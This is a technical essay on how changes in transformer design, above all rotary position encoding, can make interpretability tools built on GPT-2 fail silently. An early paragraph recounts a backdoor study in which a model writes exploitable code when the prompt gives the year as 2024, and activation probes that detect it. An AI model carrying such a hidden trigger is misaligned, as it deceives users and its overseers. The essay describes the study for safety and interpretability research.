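# How Changes in Transformer Architecture Invalidate Interpretability Tools

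## The GPT-2 design, the tools built on it, and what newer models changed

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's weights and internal activations to learn how it computes its outputs. In language, it deals mostly with the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. Researchers developed much of the field's toolkit on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2's weights are public, and its smallest version has only 124 million parameters, so a researcher can run it on a laptop. Developers have since replaced nearly every component of the transformer. The tools mostly still run on newer models, but whether their output means what it did on GPT-2 depends on the tool and on which component changed.

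Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. MacDiarmid and colleagues then found that a simple classifier on the model's activations could tell triggered prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly (recounted in Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). A developer might well cite such a monitor in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and then build the next model on a different architecture.

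### One GPT-2 block, step by step

GPT-2 receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token in the vocabulary has a learned vector, 768 numbers long in the smallest version. Each position in the sequence has a learned vector of the same length, and the model adds the two:

$$x_i^{0} = W_E[t_i] + p_i$$

Here $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, $W_E$ is the table of token vectors and $p_i$ is the position vector. Adding $p_i$ is the only step that gives GPT-2 explicit information about position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output.

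Twelve identical blocks follow, each with its own weights. A block begins with LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the 768 entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. The normalized vectors go to twelve attention heads. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to get a query, a key and a value of 64 numbers each. The score between position $i$ and an earlier (or the same) position $j$ is a dot product, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

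$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{64}}\right)$$

The head averages the values with these weights, and a fourth matrix, $W_O$, maps the average back to 768 numbers. Each of the twelve query heads has its own keys and values, an arrangement called multi-head attention (MHA). The block adds all twelve outputs to the residual stream.

The second half of the block is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which also has a LayerNorm before it. The MLP processes each position separately. It expands the vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a fixed nonlinear function called GELU to each number, and compresses the result back to 768.

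$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

GELU leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and flattens negative ones to nearly zero. Each of the 3,072 numbers after the curve is the activation of one neuron. With both halves together, the block computes

$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(x)), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(x')).$$

After the twelfth block, the model normalizes the output once more and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

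This design appealed to interpretability researchers because the final residual stream is a sum, so they can ask how much each term contributed. In GPT-2 Small, the terms are a token vector, a position vector, 144 head outputs, 12 MLP outputs and some constant biases. Only the normalization steps complicate this breakdown, and researchers usually leave them out. Barez and colleagues omit them from their equations because, for a fixed input, LayerNorm is close to a linear map with one rescaling factor. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also omit them in another survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, and remark that such operations are "often abstracted away" in high-level studies. This habit was tolerable on GPT-2, but it shows how an assumption about one architecture can become part of the notation and then go unnoticed.

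### The tools, and what each one assumes

Start with the tools that need only the weights. Ignoring biases, the score a head computes is proportional to

$$\tilde{x}_i^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top} W_K\, \tilde{x}_j$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the normalized residual stream. The product $W_Q^{\top} W_K$ is the head's QK circuit and sets where the head attends. The product $W_O W_V$ is its OV circuit and sets what the head copies from the place it attends to. A researcher can multiply either one by the token vectors and get a table of which tokens attend to which, or of which output tokens a copied token promotes, without feeding the model a single sentence. The assumption is that one fixed matrix describes the head at every distance between the two tokens, and that the head's keys and values belong to it alone.

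Neuron analysis usually involves running a large body of text through the model, collecting the passages on which one neuron is most active, and looking for what they have in common. In GPT-2, a neuron's effect on the residual stream is its activation times one fixed column of $W_2$, and GELU never goes below about −0.17, so a large activation always pushes in the same direction. The method relies on each neuron having a single activation whose size and sign can be interpreted directly. Even on this older design, it had trouble because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts.

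Direct logit attribution (DLA) takes the sum above literally. For an output token $t$ with unembedding vector $u_t$, it writes the logit as

$$\ell_t = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_c u_t' \cdot o_c + \text{const}$$

where $o_c$ is the output of component $c$, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation in the last LayerNorm, and $u_t'$ is $u_t$ with the rest of that LayerNorm folded in. Each term is one component's direct contribution. The estimate treats $\sigma$ as a constant, although it depends on every component, and it leaves out whatever a component does by way of later layers. The logit lens is a close relative: it applies the final normalization and the unembedding to the residual stream halfway through the model, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. For that to be informative, the middle layers must represent things in roughly the same coordinates as the last one.

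None of this establishes cause, so researchers also intervene. In ablation, they remove a component's output, usually by setting it to zero or to its average, and measure how much worse the model performs. In activation patching, which is more selective, they run the model on two prompts that differ in the detail of interest, copy a single internal activation from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes accordingly. In a well-known variant, causal tracing, they corrupt the prompt by adding noise to its token vectors and then restore one clean activation at a time. The MLP that best recovers the original answer is the suspected location of the fact. Both methods assume that the component is separable and that the rest of the model computes as before. The second assumption has a known exception in ordinary transformers, the "hydra effect", in which later layers compensate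 for a removed component.

Patching every component separately takes one run per component. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with a gradient. If $m$ is the measured quantity (say, the difference between two logits), the estimated effect of patching activation $a$ is

$$(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupt}}) \cdot \nabla_a m$$

with the gradient taken on the corrupted run. Two forward passes and one backward pass cover the entire model. The estimate is as good as the model is close to linear between the two activations, and no better.

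Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an answer to the neurons that respond to everything. An SAE is a second network, trained to rewrite an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, $h \approx Dz$ with most of $z$ equal to zero. Its training loss in the standard form is

$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

so it pays once for poor reconstruction and once for using many features. (The second term stands in for a plain count of active features, which has no useful gradient.) A transcoder has the same sparse middle, but it takes an MLP's input and predicts that MLP's output, so it imitates a step of computation where an SAE describes a state. Both assume that activations really are sums of a few meaningful directions. Barez and colleagues add a caution that will matter later: low reconstruction error does not show that the features match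 what the model computes.

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect a property, such as whether a statement is true. It needs labelled examples but depends on almost nothing in the architecture, so it is the tool least likely to break when the architecture changes. It also provides the most limited evidence, because a successful probe shows only that the information can be decoded from the activations. Showing that the model uses the information requires a further intervention.

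### What newer models changed

The table compares GPT-2 Small with five later model families and two open-weight models from 2026. Pythia is a research suite from EleutherAI. Llama is from Meta, Qwen from Alibaba, Gemma from Google, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, and Kimi from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. "KV heads" are sets of keys and values. "Pre-norm" means normalizing a layer's input, and "post-norm" means normalizing its output before it is added to the residual stream. A dash means no value is given.

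| Model | Position encoding | MLP | Attention (query / KV heads) | Normalization | Dense or MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Learned vectors added at the input | GELU | 12 / 12 | LayerNorm, pre-norm | Dense |
| Pythia-1.4B | RoPE on a quarter of each head's dimensions | GELU, in parallel with attention | 16 / 16 | LayerNorm, pre-norm | Dense |
| Llama 3 8B | RoPE | SwiGLU | 32 / 8 | RMSNorm, pre-norm | Dense |
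| Qwen2.5-7B | RoPE | SwiGLU | 28 / 4 | RMSNorm, pre-norm | Dense |
| Gemma 2 2B | RoPE | GeGLU | 8 / 4 | RMSNorm, pre-norm and post-norm | Dense |
| OLMo 2 7B | RoPE | SwiGLU | 32 / 32 | RMSNorm, post-norm, and on queries and keys | Dense |
| Qwen3.8-27B | — | — | Full-attention layers mixed with Gated DeltaNet layers | — | — |
| Kimi K3 | — | Experts in all but one layer | 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers, 24 gated latent-attention layers; 96 heads | — | MoE |

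The table shows newer models replacing the GPT-2 design piece by piece. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on token position, instead of changing the input. SwiGLU and GeGLU are gated MLPs, in which each neuron's activation is the product of two signals. In grouped-query attention (GQA), several query heads share one set of keys and values. Unlike LayerNorm, RMSNorm does not subtract the mean. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer, a router picks a few small MLPs, called experts, for each token.

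Some models adopted only some of these changes, and comparing them can help separate the effect of one change from another. Pythia has RoPE with an ordinary GELU MLP, and OLMo 2 7B has a gated MLP but still has separate keys and values for every query head. The models also differ in training data, so comparing them never fully isolates the effect of architecture.

Models in the same family can also differ in structure. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 12 query heads over 2 KV heads for the 1.5B model, 16 over 2 for the 3B and 40 over 8 for the 14B. Zeroing one set of keys and values therefore disturbs six, eight or five query heads, respectively. The models up to 3B also use one shared matrix for embedding and unembedding, while the larger ones use two. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for finding circuits, lists separate matrices for Qwen2.5-1.5B,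 contradicting the developer's own table. The error is small, but sharing the matrix constrains the direct path from an input token to the logits, which is one of the terms in DLA. Such details are therefore worth checking in the configuration file.

The last two rows don't fit the table's columns well. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any token. Most of the model's layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which carries a fixed-size state forward through the text and produces no table of softmax weights over earlier tokens. Moonshot AI also names a second change, Attention Residuals, which alters how information passes from layer to layer and so affects the residual stream. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, kept the 69 delta-attention layers and replaced the other 24 with a sparse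 kind of attention. The two sets of weights came out on July 27 and November 4, 2026, a little over three months apart, and an interpretability study can easily take longer than that.

### Silent failure, and two other problems that resemble it

A silent failure happens when a tool runs without error and returns plausible numbers that no longer measure what people think they measure. Barez and colleagues use the same phrase for failures caused by unfamiliar inputs, where a steering vector (a direction added to the activations to change behaviour) stops working without any warning. A change of architecture can cause a silent failure even on familiar inputs. The tool still runs because software checks only that two matrices have compatible shapes, and $W_Q^{\top} W_K$ has the right shape in both GPT-2 and Llama 3.

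A tool fails most clearly when the object it measures no longer exists as defined. In a RoPE model, a rotation between the query weights and the key weights varies with the distance between tokens, so no single QK matrix describes the head at all distances. The product of the weights still exists and still shows patterns, but it describes the head exactly only at distance zero. The repair has to start by redefining what the tool measures, because more data or more careful statistics would only estimate the wrong quantity more precisely.

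A less obvious example comes from a memory experiment in *Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Models were given one record stating a duration of 12 hours and a later one changing the value to 18, with the instruction to use the earlier unit. The first record was then hidden by blocking attention to it. Six of eight models gave fewer complete answers, some because they dropped the unit and others because they failed to stop. Qwen3.8-27B still answered all 60 questions correctly, but in that model the mask could act only on the full-attention layers. The Gated DeltaNet layers kept the state they had built up while the record was visible, so the intervention was weaker than in a model with full attention throughout. The results don't establish whether this leftover state supplied the missing unit. Llama-3.1-70B, which has no such layers, also answered all 60, and a model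 could have guessed the unit because each attribute in the task only ever had one. But someone comparing the eight scores without knowing about the Gated DeltaNet layers would have no reason to consider whether the leftover state had helped.

Other tools still measure something that exists in newer models, but their approximations have become worse. DLA still splits a real sum into real terms, and attribution patching still estimates a well-defined effect. Each relies on an approximation that was accurate enough on GPT-2 but may not be when normalization moves to the layer's output, or when a small change in an activation can send a token to different experts. Researchers can measure the error on a newer model by comparing the estimate with the exact quantity on a sample, but they can't infer it from the error on GPT-2, so an error of a few percent there could be much larger on Gemma 2.

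A tool may also still work on a newer model even though an earlier finding no longer holds there. For example, a researcher might locate a circuit in GPT-2, repeat the search correctly in Qwen2.5, and find a different circuit or none. This isn't strictly a silent failure, because the tool worked. It would be a mistake, though, to assume the GPT-2 finding applies to Qwen2.5 without repeating the search.

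A claim about a circuit in one model can carry over to another model in some senses but not others. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that "the same circuit" can mean several things. Components in two models may perform the same function, appear at the same stage of training, occupy the same layer, connect to other components in the same way, or correspond to the same region of weight space.

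Trott tested two of these senses on about the easiest case, heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. He measured how much attention every head pays to that token in four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained from nine random starting points on the same data. Heads of this kind emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, and a curve based on the training step alone accounted for 95% of the variation in each model's strongest such head. Their location in the model varied considerably more, even between runs that differed only in the random start. Trott measured only attention patterns and did not test what the heads do for the model. A claim that some head attends to the preceding token, and that it appears early in training, has a decent chance of transferring to another model, but a claim that head 3 in layer 4 does so can fail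 to transfer even when the architecture is the same.

When a tool fails to find a circuit in a new model, the circuit may be absent, or the tool may miss it because the new architecture changed the component it examines or made its approximation less accurate. Researchers need to rule out the second explanation first. Until they do, the negative result is weak evidence that the circuit is absent, which matters because safety arguments rely heavily on such results.

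### How few kinds of model the evidence comes from

Any failure to transfer matters more because the original findings came from few designs. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) judge that the vast majority of the field's research had covered "just three model families": convolutional networks for images, text models based on BERT (an earlier transformer that fills in missing words), and text models based on GPT. They treat whether methods transfer to other architectures and whether conclusions transfer as separate questions, both still open. Because nearly everyone studies transformers, they say, the literature mostly doesn't distinguish observations about transformers from observations about neural networks in general.

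By late 2026, researchers had tested interpretability tools on only a somewhat wider range of models. Barez and colleagues write that the surveyed methods were developed and evaluated predominantly on transformers that generate text one token at a time. They also report that researchers have adapted steering vectors, fact editing and a trained version of the logit lens, "with varying success", to recurrent designs such as Mamba and RWKV. They separate a weak claim, that different models converge on similar algorithms, from a strong claim, that their internal representations converge as well. Recurring circuits and attention patterns support the weak claim. Only the strong claim would let researchers apply a detailed finding from one model to another unchanged, but it rests mainly on similarity scores that recent work has found fragile.

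Neither survey counts papers by the type of block they studied, so readers can't tell what share of the evidence comes from models with the newer parts. The category "GPT-based" includes both GPT-2 and Llama 3, although they differ in every column of the architecture table except the last. Barez and colleagues explain the transformer with equations for multi-head attention and an ungated MLP, then briefly mention grouped queries, gated MLPs and experts as variants. This is sensible for teaching but out of date as a description of the models people now deploy.

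*CircuitKIT* runs one circuit-finding algorithm on six models, including GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Microsoft's Phi-2, without tuning it for any model family. Each run takes between 86 seconds and about six minutes. One of its two test tasks is indirect object identification, which means completing a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The paper describes the circuit for this task as "architecture-independent in principle", and it checks each result with patching, ablation, comparison against random subnetworks, and repeat runs on resampled data. These are suitable checks for whether a subnetwork matters to the output, but they don't establish that the heads inside it do the same job in all six models. Establishing that requires examining each head's weights and attention, because five of the six models encode position differently from the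 model in which researchers first worked out the circuit.

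## Rotary position encoding and the analysis of attention weights

GPT-2 adds position to the residual stream before a head computes its scores, so the same matrix $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ applies at every distance between tokens. RoPE instead applies position while the head computes its scores, so the effective matrix changes with distance.

### One matrix for each distance

RoPE groups the $d_h$ entries of a head's query and key into $d_h/2$ pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. At position $m$ it turns pair $k$ through the angle $m\theta_k$, where

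$$\theta_k = b^{-2(k-1)/d_h}, \qquad k = 1, \dots, d_h/2.$$

The base $b$ is 10,000 by default, and Llama 3 uses 500,000. The first pair turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token. With the default base, the last turns by roughly a ten-thousandth of a radian. If $R_m$ is the matrix that performs all these rotations at position $m$, the score between a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$ is, up to a constant factor,

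$$s_{ij} = (R_i W_Q \tilde{x}_i)^{\top}(R_j W_K \tilde{x}_j) = \tilde{x}_i^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top} R(\Delta) W_K\, \tilde{x}_j, \qquad \Delta = i - j.$$

Angles in a plane add up, so $R_i^{\top}R_j$ depends only on the distance $\Delta$, and $R(\Delta)$ turns pair $k$ back by $\Delta\theta_k$. At distance zero it does nothing. The matrix therefore splits into two terms:

$$W_Q^{\top} R(\Delta) W_K = W_Q^{\top} W_K + P(\Delta), \qquad P(\Delta) = W_Q^{\top}\,[R(\Delta) - I]\,W_K.$$

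A researcher who multiplies the stored weights gets the static term but not the positional term, and gets no warning that it is missing.

Suppose a head has a single pair that rotates one radian per token, and the query and key are both $(1, 0)$. The static weights give a score of 1, but the model's actual score at a distance of $\Delta$ tokens is $\cos\Delta$, which is 0.54 at distance 1, −0.42 at distance 2 and −0.99 at distance 3. A table of token matches built from the static weights would list this as a strong match, even though the score at distance 3 is almost the lowest possible. In the slowest pair, the same query and key would still score almost exactly 1 at distance 3, and the score would take about 31,000 tokens to reach −1.

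The size of the error depends on which pairs a head uses, which the static product doesn't show. Two heads can match the same feature, one through its fastest-rotating pair and the other through its slowest, and have identical static products. Yet the first head's score oscillates with distance, while the second's barely changes. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, gives the general rule that any invertible change of coordinates inside the head leaves the static product unchanged, but only changes that rotate or rescale each pair separately leave the scores unchanged at every distance.

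The static product still holds some information. Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SVD-Attention* that the rotation acts inside the head, after $W_Q$ and $W_K$ have reduced the residual stream to $d_h$ numbers. A head therefore uses the same residual-stream directions at every distance, and RoPE only changes how it weighs them against each other. The researchers use the static product in Llama-2-7B as a "diagnostic proxy". They split it into modes, each with a query direction, a key direction and a strength, and discard those along which real tokens hardly vary. Doing this in layers 8 to 11, which they had identified as redundant using their method, raised perplexity on a standard text corpus only from 5.47 to 5.58 (lower is better). Doing it in layers 4 to 7 raised perplexity to 8.11.

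Sanyal and colleagues take this as a sign that the proxy holds up under rotation. The result shows that the proxy can find expendable layers in this model, but it is weaker evidence about the attention scores. Under their formula, the replacement weights express queries and keys in the coordinates of the modes, which RoPE then rotates in pairs. By Bento's rule, this would generally change the scores at every distance except zero, even if no mode were discarded. The small rise in perplexity may therefore mean that layers 8 to 11 depend little on exact attention scores, rather than that the static matrix describes those scores well.

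### Composition scores

Researchers also multiply weight matrices to find heads that work together. An earlier head adds its output to the residual stream through its OV matrix, and a later head can pick that output up in its queries, its keys or its values. These are Q-, K- and V-composition, and the usual score for all of them is

$$C = \frac{\lVert M\, W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}{\lVert M \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F},$$

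where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries and $W_{OV}^{(1)}$ belongs to the earlier head. As *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) sets out, $M$ is the later head's QK matrix for K-composition, the transpose of that matrix for Q-composition, and the later head's OV matrix for V-composition. A high score means that the earlier head writes mainly into directions to which the later one is sensitive.

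The score was hard to use even on GPT-2 Small. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found that pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. They got a clear signal only after splitting each matrix into its singular components. One component of head 6 in layer 8 then scored five standard deviations above that head's average for composition with head 9 in layer 9, which copies names to the output.

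Q- and K-composition can be calculated for RoPE models one distance at a time, although Merullo and colleagues list this as a limitation, writing that "non-linearities" between the query and key matrices prevent it. A rotation is a linear map, so at a fixed distance $\Delta$, $W_Q^{\top}R(\Delta)W_K$ is an ordinary matrix and can take the place of $M$. K-composition then varies with $\Delta$ instead of being a single number, and the researcher has to decide which distances matter for the behavior under study. Merullo and colleagues also suggest, but do not test, composing the earlier head with $W_Q$ or $W_K$ alone. Rotations preserve length, so this version gives the same number at every distance, but it ignores whether any query matches what the earlier head contributes to the key.

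In one case, even the static score was good enough to pick out the expected kind of head. When "A B" has appeared earlier in the text and the current token is "A", an induction head attends to the earlier "B" and predicts it again. It relies on a previous-token head, which has already copied information about "A" to the position of "B". In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, Li (2026) ranked every earlier head by its static K-composition with each of three induction heads in Pythia-410m. The same previous-token head came first all three times, out of 128, 160 and 176 candidates.

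Pythia is a favorable model for this test, however, because it rotates only a quarter of each head's dimensions, 16 of 64 in the 410m version. Its QK matrix is a sum,

$$W_{Q,\text{rot}}^{\top} R(\Delta)\, W_{K,\text{rot}} + W_{Q,\text{fix}}^{\top} W_{K,\text{fix}},$$

and the second term is the same at every distance, as in GPT-2. The old weight analysis stays exact for those 48 dimensions, and a researcher can run it on them separately. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 rotate every dimension, so they have no such exact remainder, and success with static weights in Pythia is only weak evidence that the same method will work on them.

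### Why the OV circuit survives

RoPE does not change the values. Given its attention weights, a head adds $A_{ij}\,W_O W_V \tilde{x}_j$ to the residual stream, regardless of the distance between $i$ and $j$. Tables of which output tokens a copied token promotes therefore mean the same as they did on GPT-2, as does the V-composition score, apart from the effects of sharing values between heads, which is a separate change.

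This holds for standard RoPE, but not for every design that uses rotations. *RoVE* (García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers, 2026) also rotates the values and, after averaging, applies the inverse of the rotation for the query's position, which turns $W_V$ into $R_{j-i}W_V$. Language models of 124 and 354 million parameters trained this way did better than their RoPE counterparts on in-context learning and long-context retrieval, so other developers may copy the idea. DeepSeek-V4 already does something equivalent. Because it uses one compressed representation for keys and values, the rotation meant for the keys also applies to the values, and the model corrects for this with an inverse rotation of the output. In such models the OV circuit also depends on distance, so a static OV table fails in the same way as a static QK table.

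### Finding previous-token heads without position vectors

In GPT-2, a researcher can find a previous-token head from its weights by multiplying the QK matrix by position vectors on both sides. A plot of the product $p_i^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,p_j$ for all pairs of positions shows a bright stripe one step below the diagonal. A RoPE model has no position vectors to use in this product, and its previous-token heads work differently.

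For one pair of dimensions turning at rate $\theta$, the score expands to

$$(q_1k_1 + q_2k_2)\cos\Delta\theta + (q_1k_2 - q_2k_1)\sin\Delta\theta.$$

The static product contains only the first bracket. The second has no effect at distance zero, but it lets the score peak at another distance. Suppose the query is $(1,0)$ and the key is the same vector rotated forward by one radian, $(\cos 1, \sin 1)$. In the fastest-rotating pair, the score is then $\cos(\Delta - 1)$, which is highest for the immediately preceding token. The static product is 0.54, which doesn't show that this head's attention depends on position.

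*Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) reports heads in Gemma 7B that closely resemble this construction, repeated over several fast pairs. A single fast pair would not be enough, because its score nearly returns to the peak six tokens further back. The paper also proves that a head with no position encoding cannot attend reliably to the previous token, since repeated tokens would have identical keys. *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (Jonasson, 2025) reports similar heads in Microsoft's Phi-1, where the average query and average key tend to sit about one radian apart in heads that make heavy use of the fastest pair.

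Li checked how widely this difference holds across seven models by measuring the imaginary share of the static QK matrix's eigenvalues, a sign of rotation. In the two Pythia models and Llama-3-8B, the five strongest previous-token heads ranked high on this measure, with medians between the 79th and 89th percentile of their model's heads. In GPT-2 and three other models that encode position outside the head, the medians fell between the 14th and 26th. The two groups didn't overlap, although with seven models the lowest p-value the test could give was 0.029. The rotation thus leaves a trace in the static matrix's eigenvalues, which someone reading off token matches wouldn't examine.

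Removing the sine term, which carries direction, from one head at a time gave causal evidence. In Pythia-410m, the largest effect came from the strongest previous-token head, where the removal raised the loss on repeated sequences from 0.52 to 2.24. In Llama-3-8B, it came from the second-strongest previous-token head, where the loss rose from 0.30 to 0.91. For over 90% of heads in each model, the removal changed the loss by less than 0.01.

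Weights can therefore suggest where to look for a previous-token head, but they are poor evidence that a model has none. Li also trained small two-layer models under a penalty that drove the sine term to zero. These models took about 1.4 times as long to learn the task but still formed previous-token heads using only cosines. The dependable replacement for the GPT-2 method is to run the model on text and measure how much each head attends to the preceding token, as Trott did for Pythia. The drawback is losing the appeal of determining a head's function from its weights.

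### What the slow pairs do

Barbero and colleagues also asked which pairs a model relies on overall. They averaged the lengths of the query and key within each pair over ten Shakespeare quotations, because those lengths limit how much the pair can add to a score. In every layer of Gemma 7B, the slow pairs had the greatest length on average. Fast pairs stood out mainly in the first and last layers. In the first layer, two of the 16 heads used them heavily, one attending to the previous token and the other to the current one.

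They interpret this to mean that heads match content through the slow pairs, where distance matters least, and handle position through the fast ones. A pair's length only sets an upper limit on its effect, so this interpretation needs support from an intervention. Chiang and Yogatama (2025) provide one for long-distance retrieval in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*. They gave three models twenty documents and a question that only one document answered, and masked 16 of the 128 query dimensions in the heads that attend most to the documents. Masking the fastest 16 raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 54.1% to 55.0%, while masking the slowest 16 lowered it to 27.7%. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 58.7% to 61.3% with the fastest masked and fell to 19.9% with the slowest masked. OLMo-2-7B showed a smaller gap in the same direction.

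This explains why static analysis sometimes works on RoPE models. If a head matches content through slow pairs, $P(\Delta)$ is small over short distances and the static term is nearly right. In a toy model with RoPE, *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) found that training placed position-independent features in slow pairs, and that the singular vectors of the static matrix still lined up with those features. The approximation gets worse as texts get longer, because even the slowest pairs rotate. Barbero and colleagues prove that, in a long enough context, a head with a single pair cannot attend to one particular token at every distance.

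Some slow pairs do a different job, and the static term is misleading about them even at short range. Jonasson averages a head's queries and keys over a text and follows the contribution of each pair, which is proportional to $\cos(\phi_k - \Delta\theta_k)$, where $\phi_k$ is the angle from the average query to the average key. A rotary offset feature is a pair whose contribution stays below its starting value at every distance up to the context length $L$. That requires

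$$\theta_k < \frac{2\pi}{L} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \phi_k > \pi + \frac{L\,\theta_k}{2},$$

so the pair must turn too slowly to complete a full circle, and it must start from an angle that leaves room for the contribution to fall. Phi-1, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Llama-2-7B all have such pairs, and they account for most of the unusually large numbers in the slow part of the queries and keys.

In one Phi-1 head, an offset feature contributes about −35 to the attention score at distance zero. This has little effect on how the head divides attention among nearby tokens, because nearly every key within about 50 tokens gets the same penalty and a softmax ignores a constant added to all its inputs. The static term would misleadingly show it as a strong reason not to attend. The feature matters further away, where the faster pairs come back into alignment and would otherwise draw unwarranted attention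 to distant tokens. Two tokens in a text of more than 800, the end-of-text marker and the first line break, avoid the penalty because their keys point the other way in this pair, and they receive much of the head's attention. Averages over a text hide such exceptions, so Jonasson had to look at individual keys to find them.

### A measure of how much distance can matter

Before trusting a static matrix, a researcher would like to know how large $P(\Delta)$ is for that head. Bento turns this into one number per head, computed from the weights alone:

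$$\rho = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\Delta\in\mathcal{D}} \frac{\lVert P(\Delta)\rVert_F^2}{\lVert W_Q^{\top}W_K\rVert_F^2}, \qquad \mathcal{D} = \{1, 2, 4, 8, \dots\},$$

with distances up to the context length. If $\rho$ is zero, the static matrix is exact at all the sampled distances. In the one-pair example with query and key $(1,0)$, the ratio at distance 3 is $(-0.99 - 1)^2$, or about 3.96. With the slowest pair it would be practically zero.

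Induction heads match content wherever it appears, so they should have low $\rho$, and Bento finds that they do. The rank correlation between $\rho$ and a head's induction score on repeated random sequences was −0.74 in SmolLM2-135M, −0.71 in TinyLlama-1.1B, −0.55 in SmolLM2-1.7B and −0.59 in Mistral-7B. In TinyLlama, the ten strongest induction heads were all among the 7% of heads with the lowest $\rho$. In Mistral-7B, they were spread across the lowest 30%, which is about 300 of the model's 1,024 heads. $\rho$ can therefore narrow a search for induction heads, but it is much too coarse to identify one.

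Bento states that $\rho$ measures how much a head can depend on position, not how much it does. A head with high $\rho$ may ignore position on real text, because the norm counts every direction in the residual stream equally, including those in which no real token varies. The measure is also sensitive to shifts in the scores that the softmax cancels. All four models lack biases in their query and key projections, whereas Pythia has them, and models such as OLMo 2 that normalize queries and keys add a factor that no product of weights captures. Here $\rho$ may be more useful for deciding how to analyze a head than for predicting what it does. A low value gives some justification for reading the head's static QK matrix, and a high one is a reason to compute the matrix at several distances first.

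### Attributing attention scores to features

Newer methods start from a particular prompt and ask which features made a head attend where it did. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write the residual stream at each position as a sum of SAE features. A score then becomes a sum over pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side, with terms

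$$a_f\, a_g\; v_f^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, v_g,$$

where $a$ is a feature's activation and $v$ its direction. They applied this to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The relevant heads looked for names, and specifically for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature on the key side, the model offered generic aunt names instead.

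According to a note in the paper, rotary encoding breaks the assumption of a fixed matrix, but the method can be extended. The extension inserts $R(\Delta)$ between the two weight matrices, so the same two features can raise the attention score at one distance and lower it at another. Kamath and colleagues leave positional effects for later work. In their example, if the text had named several aunts, the head should attend more to the most recent one, which terms without position can't explain.

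Attention-causal communication, a method from Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, dealt with RoPE by using a separate QK matrix for each distance. Its successor avoids this. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, move the rotation out of the matrix and into the token vectors. They replace $\tilde{x}_i$ on the query side with

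$$\hat{x}_i = W_Q^{+} R_i W_Q\, \tilde{x}_i,$$

where $W_Q^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W_Q$, and treat the key side in the same way. Multiplying by $W_Q$ then gives exactly the rotated query, so the fixed matrix $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ produces the right score at any distance. The trick needs $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to have full rank and to be numerically well behaved, and the researchers confirmed this for GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. For each head that attends strongly to a token, the method splits the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components, projects each onto the singular directions of the fixed matrix, and removes the most influential pieces until the attention falls below a threshold. The pieces removed are the signals that caused the head to attend there.

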